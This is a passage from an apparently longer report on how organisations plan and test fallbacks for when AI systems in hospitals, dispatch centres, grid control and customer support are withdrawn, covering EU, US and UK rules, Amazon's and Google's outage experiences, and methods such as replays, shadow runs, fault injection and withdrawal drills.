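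In its guidance, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, expects providers to supply backup copies, safe ways to fail and recovery tools, and expects deployers to know the backup plans. But its example of redundancy is a police system for detecting false crime reports that runs in several data centers. This kind of failover doesn't help if the model itself is wrong. AESIA also calls for systems that can shut down automatically if nobody responds to an alert in time. At a dispatch center with no fallback ready, an automatic shutdown could do more harm than the original fault.

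### Which services the Act covers

The EU has postponed these duties. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

Annex III includes systems that classify emergency calls, set dispatch priorities or triage emergency patients. The Commission published draft guidelines with examples on May 19, 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). In the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a tool that listens to a call and helps judge its severity is high-risk, but one that only transcribes the call is not. The triage example covers tools that prioritize patients without making a clinical assessment. A tool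 that makes a clinical assessment may count as a medical device, and the later date could then apply.

The European Commission's draft *Critical Infrastructure* puts systems that forecast electricity demand outside the high-risk group, because other systems handle the grid's main safety functions. It also excludes systems that forecast imbalances between supply and demand, although the Commission accepts that a fault in one could affect the grid's stability. A billing assistant would probably fall outside the group too. The Commission does not treat its examples as a complete list and may still update them.

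### US federal rules and NIST's framework

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), requires federal agencies to have a plan for discontinuing "high-impact" AI that performs poorly. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. According to the National Law Review, the memo gave agencies a year to document a set of minimum practices, including safeguards for human intervention. Agencies must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not comply, but this requirement doesn't specify what should do the work afterward.

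An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. An agency with no fallback can make that argument more easily, so poor preparation could become a reason to keep a noncompliant model running. The memo also requires an impact assessment that considers the effects of *not* using the AI. An agency could use that assessment to describe the fallback and estimate its expected harm. The rules apply to a federal veterans' hospital but not to a private hospital or a city's dispatch center.

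The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that organizations have ways to replace, disengage or deactivate an AI system that isn't performing as intended. It also recommends contingency processes for failures in high-risk AI from outside suppliers. But the framework is voluntary, and an organization could follow much of this guidance with a reliable off switch and no fallback.

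### Operational resilience rules in finance

The UK rules on impact tolerances require a firm to keep each important service within its tolerance during severe but plausible disruptions. Shelby points out that an AI system supporting such a service is one of the resources the firm has to plan for. The rules don't specify which fallback a bank should use, but a bank that can't run an important service without its model will find it very hard to comply.

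The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025 and covers AI as it does other information technology. It requires firms to have continuity plans and, for outside services that support critical functions, to identify alternatives and plan how to move to them. Of the texts discussed here, DORA comes closest to demanding a fallback. But an exit plan that takes six months to carry out would not help right away when a model fails, so a bank also needs a faster option.

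Neither the UK rules nor DORA applies to hospitals, dispatch centers or grid operators.

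## Testing a fallback before an incident

A fallback that nobody has used may fail when a service needs it, or make the incident worse. Some engineers therefore argue against having one at all. Jacob Gabrielson, a senior engineer at Amazon, explains in an article for AWS, its cloud-computing business, why the company almost never uses fallbacks in its own software.

### Amazon's case against fallbacks

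Gabrielson's main example is an outage of Amazon's retail site in about 2001. The site had begun to show how quickly each product could ship, but the supply-chain database that held this information was too slow to handle every request from the web servers. Engineers therefore gave each server a cache, a program that keeps copies of recent results. They also wrote a fallback that made a server query the database directly if its cache stopped working.

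Amazon's fallback, which was to query the database directly when a cache failed, worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. The web servers were all waiting for it, so no pages loaded. Amazon's warehouses worldwide used the same database, so they stopped too. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the shipping estimates.

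A test could easily miss this. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 servers, and each cache answers 95% of its server's requests. If an engineer switches off one cache, the load on the database rises by 19%, which it can probably handle, but if all 100 caches fail, the load rises to 20 times the usual.

Gabrielson also argues more generally that engineers find it hard to reproduce the conditions in which a fallback starts, so a fault in it can stay hidden for years, until the people who wrote it have forgotten how it works. He adds that the fallback is usually worse than the main system in some way, so switching to it creates a second problem. If the fallback is more reliable, he asks why it isn't used all the time. Anyone who uses an AI model should try to answer that question. In the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, the paper score NEWS did better than the Epic index, so a hospital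 that tests NEWS as a fallback for that index may decide to switch to it permanently.

Amazon prefers to make the main system more reliable rather than add a fallback. A hospital that rents a model can't make its provider's system more reliable, and engineering can't prevent a legal order. Gabrielson accepts that some services need a fallback anyway. When an airport's display boards fail, someone has to write the flights on whiteboards, even if that works badly. AWS's guidance for customers, *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies*, also discourages fallbacks in general. If a system does need another path after a failure, the guidance recommends testing that path and keeping it much simpler than the usual one.

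### Which fallbacks can run all the time

When a fallback is unavoidable, Gabrielson recommends running it continuously alongside the main system and using the answers of both, for example by choosing between them at random. He would then call it failover, because the second path no longer runs only in an emergency.

Regular use is a good way to test a second AI model kept as a fallback. A support department whose assistant resolves 700 contacts an hour could send 35 of them to another provider's model. If that provider retired the model or changed the format of its answers, the department would find out the same day. Regular use works even better for rules, which cost almost nothing to run. At the Swedish dispatch centers, nurses ask the structured questions before the model runs, so they use their fallback on every call.

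A large human staff can't run alongside the model in this way, because the department would have to employ the 71 extra people per shift whom the model was supposed to make unnecessary. It could give its agents 2% of the model's contacts, or 14 an hour, which would take one or two more people per shift. The agents would notice when an instruction was out of date or a screen had changed. But the department would still have to switch the model off to find out whether another 71 people would come in at short notice, and whether the login system would accept them all at once.

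### Replaying past cases

The easiest test is to run past cases through the fallback and compare its answers with what happened. A triage desk could have a replacement model assign urgency levels to 1,000 recent patients, or have nurses assign them from written summaries that leave out the original model's recommendations. The summaries should contain only what the nurse knew at the time. If they include a blood result that arrived an hour later, the fallback will look better than it is.

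The choice of days matters as much as the number of cases. A thousand patients from an ordinary week may include nobody from a heatwave or a bus crash, so the desk should add cases from its worst days and report their results separately. A support department has to disconnect the refund system before it replays old conversations, or the replacement may pay last month's refunds again.

A model can also replay cases at the rate of the busiest hour to test the backup's capacity. Providers limit how many requests a customer can send, and an account opened only for emergencies may have a low limit. If the limit is five requests a minute, the backup model can answer 300 an hour, less than half of what the department needs.

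People are harder to test by replaying past cases. For example, a nurse reading case summaries in a quiet office has no queue of patients waiting and can't see that a patient has turned grey.

### Shadow runs on live cases

A shadow run of the fallback on live cases can expose problems that a replay misses, such as an expired password, a broken data feed or an unrecorded breathing rate. It also keeps the fallback's results up to date.

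How much an operator can learn from a shadow run depends on the service. A grid operator can score a simple forecast against actual demand without using it, so a shadow run is nearly as informative as real use. In customer support, each customer message depends on the assistant's previous reply. A shadow run can show only how the backup model would have answered the next message, because the customer never sees that answer. To find out whether the backup can finish a conversation, the company has to let it talk to customers.

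### Sending the fallback a share of real cases

If mistakes are easy to correct and do little harm, the service can give the fallback a small share of real cases. These should be chosen at random, because if staff send the fallback only easy cases, its results will look better than they would in a full withdrawal. In the support example, 35 contacts an hour for ten hours a day would add up to 4,900 in two weeks, enough to measure a success rate of about 85% to within one percentage point.

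This test is suitable for billing questions but less so for requests that move money, unless a person approves each payment. At a triage desk, for a random one in twenty patients, nurses could decide before they see the model's recommendation.

Sending a small share of requests to the fallback tests its quality but not its capacity. For example, Amazon's fallback would have passed a test that turned off only one cache.

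### Injecting faults

Engineers can also break something on purpose, which they call fault injection. Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, did this with traffic lights at a simulated crossroads. A language model reads messages about emergency vehicles, such as an ambulance coming from the east, and turns them into priorities for the program that controls the lights. If the model fails, the program keeps controlling the lights without them. The researchers made the model fail in a random share of the runs.

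| Share of runs in which the model failed | Average wait for emergency vehicles | Average wait for all vehicles | Vehicles through the crossroads per interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 s | 77.5 s | 9.26 |
| 10% | 28.4 s | 76.8 s | 9.98 |
| 50% | 47.9 s | 76.2 s | 10.15 |
| 100% | 72.4 s | 74.9 s | 10.31 |

Without the model, emergency vehicles waited three times as long, while traffic as a whole moved slightly faster. A city that tracked only the average for all traffic would conclude that losing the model had helped. The fallback was still better for ambulances than traffic lights on a fixed timetable, under which they waited 91.2 seconds.

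In each run, the model was either available throughout or missing throughout, so the rows for 10% and 50% add little. They are weighted averages of the first and last rows. The emergency wait at 10%, for instance, is 0.9 × 23.5 + 0.1 × 72.4 = 28.4. This leaves an important gap, because the test didn't cover what happens if the model fails while an ambulance is already on its way. An operator that copies this method should make the model fail halfway through a case.

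The test equipment can also be faulty. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes tests that injected faults into AI agents that work out value-added tax. The researchers made an agent time out, gave it a false result, or cut off a shared tool. A defect in the test software spoiled the original timeout runs, so the researchers repeated them. Anyone who injects a fault should check that it happened before concluding that the service survived it. In the repeated runs, one arrangement of agents became 16 percentage points more accurate when an agent timed out, which suggests that the substitute did the job better than the original.

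A support department should inject faults that are hard to detect as well as obvious ones. A timeout will trigger almost any circuit breaker, but a refusal that arrives with a success code, as Claude Fable 5's did, may not.

Engineers also need a tested way to undo the fault. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an experiment in which Google engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to find out what depended on it. Within minutes, users inside and outside the company lost access to key systems. The engineers stopped the test and tried to restore the permissions, but the rollback procedure failed because nobody had tried it in a test environment. They restored access by another method within an hour. Google now requires engineers to test the rollback procedure before a large experiment of this kind.

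### Planning a withdrawal drill

In a withdrawal drill, the operator switches the model off for part of a shift and the service runs on its fallback. It is the most expensive test and the only one that covers the people, the software and the queue together. The table gives a possible plan for a triage desk that sees ten patients an hour.

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The model's supplier is unreachable from 1 to 5 p.m. on a busy Monday |
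| Notice | Managers know the date; triage nurses know only the month |
| Stop conditions | An average wait above 20 minutes, eight dangerously low triage levels, or a major accident nearby |
| Time to switch | From the loss of the model to the first patient sorted without it |
| Cases waiting | A count every 15 minutes |
| Error rate | A senior nurse's review of every level |
| Time to recover | From the model's return until waits are back to normal |

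The model can keep running as a safety net, with its recommendations visible only to the senior nurse. If a colleague gives a patient a dangerously low level, she corrects it before the patient sits down to wait. Stopping at the first such error would end nearly every drill early, because nurses in the earlier example made this mistake with 10% of patients even under normal conditions. At that rate, about four errors are likely among 40 patients, and eight or more would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

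Someone other than the triage staff should take the measurements. During the Swedish records failure, Norrköping had by far the worst crowding of the three departments and was the only one with no workload figures. Wretborn and colleagues explain that the department was too busy to collect them safely.

The main danger of a drill in a support department is that it runs too long. With 34 people on shift, the queue grows by 660 contacts an hour without the model and shrinks by only 40 an hour after it returns. If managers want to clear the backlog within two hours, they have to end the drill when 80 people are waiting, after about seven minutes. That is long enough to test the switch to the fallback but not much else. They could instead withdraw the model from a random tenth of its contacts. The queue would then grow by 30 an hour, and a three-hour drill would leave 90 people waiting, a backlog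 staff could clear in a little over two hours.

An announced drill tests whether the fallback works, and an unannounced one also tests whether staff notice that the model is unavailable and can find the instructions. It makes sense to start with announced drills, because they are enough to reveal obvious faults.

The scenario should change from one drill to the next. To simulate a legal order, organizers might forbid every version of the model. To simulate an attack, they might also take away the passwords that the model used. Simulating a model that gives wrong answers is too dangerous with real patients but can be done in a simulator. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a German exercise in which organizers secretly manipulated the patient monitors of 20 intensive-care nurses. Only about 60% of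 the nurses recognized that something was wrong with the equipment.

Bae and colleagues also cite a study of 39 computer failures that disrupted emergency care in Dutch hospitals. Of these failures, 44% affected several hospital sites at once. A dispatch center that plans to pass its overflow to a neighbor should therefore run at least one drill in which the neighbor has lost the same system.

### What hospitals found

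Small drills in real workplaces turn up many faults. *In-situ simulations to detect patient safety threats during in-hospital cardiac arrest* reports on 36 exercises on the wards of four hospitals, which uncovered 30 faults in equipment, software and organization. In one exercise a defibrillator had no electrodes attached, and in another staff couldn't find the instrument they needed to insert a breathing tube. The hospitals could have prevented all but one of the faults themselves. Real emergencies interrupted six of the exercises, so a drill plan needs a way to stop the drill at once.

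Planned shutdowns let hospitals test a fallback on a larger scale. Staff at Severance Hospital in Seoul, South Korea, had held mock drills before the 90-minute shutdown mentioned earlier, which took place on August 13, 2023. During the shutdown, 282 people used an emergency prescribing program that ran on the hospital's messaging software. According to *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications*, the 22 prescriptions took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds each from the doctor's order to completion.

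The survey afterward may have been more useful than the shutdown itself. Of the 93 people who replied, only 11 thought they could always prescribe on paper, the hospital's older fallback, if the computers failed. Another 74 thought they would need written guidelines, and eight thought it impossible.

Because of the advance warning, the test may also have missed a weakness. The emergency program needed a current list of patients, and staff copied it across just before the shutdown. In a sudden failure, they would have had to rely on the last automatic copy, which might have been out of date.

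Yongin Severance Hospital, also in South Korea, held its drill in a computer model of the building in July 2024. Bae and colleagues report that 60 staff took seven simulated patients from registration to payment without the usual records system, and completed every case. The drill exposed missing features in the emergency prescribing program, which the hospital can now add. It is much weaker evidence of how the hospital would cope with a real failure. Each simulated patient took 35 minutes on average, and the hospital has about 3,500 outpatient visits a day. If those visits were spread over ten hours and took as long, about 200 patients would be in the process at any moment. The 60 staff had also taken part in the previous year's exercise.

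The Swedish records system failed after an update that had not been tested at full scale. Clinical staff had proposed such a test, but managers refused, mainly for lack of resources. The new version of the software needed more server capacity than the county had, and Wretborn and colleagues think the test would most likely have prevented the breakdown.

### What Google's drills found

Google has run some of the best-documented drills, breaking its own systems for several days each year. *Weathering the Unexpected*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the program as it was in 2012. The organizers also keep key experts and managers out of the exercise to see whether the others can cope without them.

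In one drill, a simulated earthquake disabled a data center near the company's headquarters. Some teams quickly moved their services to the computers on their desks. The organizers then disconnected the headquarters too, since the earthquake would have hit both sites. Other offices were supposed to take over the emergency alerts, but the system for redirecting those alerts had also failed. The engineers hadn't anticipated these common-cause failures in their own company.

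Many of the problems had little to do with software. In the first drill, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. More than 100 people found it the next time, but the line could hold only 40. At a data center running on generators, staff had to buy diesel without the usual approvals. They didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, and one employee offered to put a six-figure bill on his own credit card.

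Google's drills take hundreds of people several days, and some have caused real outages and lost revenue. Google limits the damage by requiring a plan for reversing each test and keeping a central team ready to step in. A team that already knows its service would fail a test can skip it, but the service still counts as having failed. A hospital could use the same rule. A department with no second triage nurse doesn't need a drill to learn that it will have long queues when its AI model is down, and it can spend the money on hiring one instead.

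### Drills in grid control rooms

Grid operators often train their staff on simulators and rehearse the loss of a whole control center. Published results about the loss of an AI forecast are much harder to find. NESO's 206-minute maintenance shutdown in July 2026 is only weak evidence of how a shutdown would go during a storm, because NESO chose a day with suitable conditions.

A grid operator could run a drill without risking the power supply. One team would schedule the next day's power plants using the simple forecast, while the regular team ran the grid as usual. Afterward, the operator could compare both schedules with actual demand and see how often the one based on the simple forecast would have run short of reserve.

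### What a run of successes proves

Tests are better at finding faults than at proving that none remain. A wrong phone number will show up in the first drill. A fault that affects one switchover in five has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in ten drills. Showing that failures are rare takes far more drills.

The earlier rule of thumb for a returning model, that n cases without an error put the error rate below about 3/n, also applies to fallbacks. If a fallback fails with probability p each time staff use it, the chance that it works n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the exact upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which the table shows for several values of n.

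| Successes in a row | How long this takes | Failure rate probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Five years of yearly drills | 45% |
| 12 | One year of monthly drills | 22% |
| 60 | Five years of monthly drills | 4.9% |
| 300 | 25 years of monthly drills, or one night of automatic switches | 1.0% |

In the earlier triage example, a replacement model was the better choice if its chance of failing was below about 11%. Supporting that figure would take 26 successful tests in a row, which is feasible for software. In the same example, two nurses had a 1% chance of being unable to do the work. No hospital will ever hold the 299 drills needed to confirm that, so that estimate has to come from judgment and records of how often both nurses were busy.

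One failure in 60 drills raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 4.9% to 7.7%, which is less than people might expect. Repairing the fault improves the fallback, but strictly the count then starts again, because the earlier drills tested a different system. Staff turnover has a similar effect. If half of a call center's agents leave every year, most of the people who took part in a drill three years ago have gone.

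The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real incidents. An engineer can run 300 automatic switches in one night, but if the backup fails only under heavy load, all 300 will succeed because load is low at night. Replaying 3,000 patients gives a good estimate of how often the fallback chooses the wrong level, but it doesn't test whether staff can start the fallback. Even if all 22 emergency prescriptions in Seoul were right, the true error rate could have been as high as 13%. For the seven simulated patients in Yongin, the corresponding figure is 35%.

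### Why tests at quiet hours mislead

Operators like to test when few people will notice. Severance Hospital scheduled an upgrade for 2 a.m. on a Sunday, when it had no outpatients and the fewest operations and emergency arrivals. That was the right time for an upgrade, but a fallback that works then may fail on a busy afternoon, because waiting times rise very steeply as staff approach their limit.

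For example, the triage desk might have one nurse who needs five minutes per patient without the model. If four patients arrive an hour, they wait two and a half minutes on average. If ten arrive an hour, the work is two and a half times as much, but the average wait is ten times as long, at 25 minutes.

A drill could mislead the support department even more. Suppose the department runs it early on a Sunday, when only 300 contacts arrive an hour in total and all 34 agents are at work. The agents can answer everything themselves with an average wait of 34 seconds, and the managers record a success. On a weekday with 1,000 contacts an hour, the same agents following the same procedure would fall behind by 660 contacts every hour.

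During quiet hours, such as the night shift, there may also be fewer new employees, or fewer of the specialists who know how to restart the system. CRICO's *EHR Downtime*, a summary of hospital guidelines for clinicians, advises holding drills at different times and places, and asks clinicians to speak up if nobody has held one during a shift they usually work.

A service might hold its first drill on a quiet morning with extra staff, the next on an ordinary afternoon, and a later one at a normal peak. It shouldn't test on the worst day of the year, when a failed drill could hurt people. To estimate how the backup would perform on such a day, it can combine the handling times from its drills with the queueing formulas, or replay its busiest day through the backup at full speed.

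### Rules that require testing

Financial firms have the clearest legal duties. Under Article 11 of the EU's DORA, all but the smallest must test their technology continuity plans at least once a year, and again after substantive changes to systems that support critical or important functions. The tests must include scenarios for cyberattacks and for switching from the main systems to the backups. A bank that replaces its payment-screening rules with a machine-learning model would probably have to test again.

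UK firms must also test whether they can stay within their impact tolerances. The test can be a paper exercise, a simulation or a trial on live systems, so a bank may be able to comply without switching a model off. A bank that complies this way learns whether its plan is consistent, but not whether anyone can carry it out.

A NERC standard, EOP-008, requires North American grid operators to rehearse the loss of their control center every year. They must measure how long the switch to the backup takes, then run on the backup for at least two continuous hours. The standard covers the control center's functions as a whole and was not written with AI forecasts in mind. A two-hour drill would also be too short to test the loss of a forecast. ERCOT's five-minute forecasts reach two hours ahead, so the drill could end just as the last good forecast ran out.

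US hospitals have federal guidance on the loss of electronic records. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a self-assessment guide from the government's health technology office, recommends holding an unannounced drill at least once a year, testing a read-only copy of the records every week, restoring a full backup every month and testing the backup site every quarter. Journal of AHIMA's *Building EHR Resilience* reports that, from the 2026 assessment year, hospitals in a federal Medicare program must attest that they have completed the series of assessments that includes this guide.

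Completing an assessment is easier than holding a drill, because a hospital can mark any practice on the form as "not implemented". A drill in which records are unavailable also differs from withdrawing a triage model. Nurses practice sorting patients on paper, since the model usually goes down with the records, but not the harder case in which the screens work normally and the recommendations are wrong.

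### Proving that people can work without AI

Airline pilots must regularly prove their skills in a simulator. The EU requires 48 hours every three years, according to *Flight rules for clinical AI*. The paper proposes regular simulator training for clinicians who work with AI, so that they learn when to question it. Some surgeons already rehearse rare complications, but their hospitals seldom organize this systematically.

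Simulator training tests individuals and teams. A more demanding test would require the whole organization to show that it can run for a set time, such as 72 hours, without AI and within agreed limits on errors and delays. A long test would reveal problems that a four-hour drill can't, such as exhausted staff, missing night cover and a backlog of paper records that nobody has time to enter.

The cost would vary widely. A triage desk might need one extra nurse around the clock, or 72 hours of work. The support department would need 71 extra people on every shift, which at $30 an hour would cost about $153,000 per test, if it could find that many people. A uniform 72-hour rule would therefore be too burdensome for a company that answers billing questions. It is more reasonable for a hospital or a dispatch center, which can't close while its model is down.

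A hospital could also build up to the full period. It might hold an eight-hour drill each quarter, on a different shift each time, and run two or three back to back once the short ones go well. A regulator that wants proof should ask for the measurements from these drills, including any that staff had to stop.
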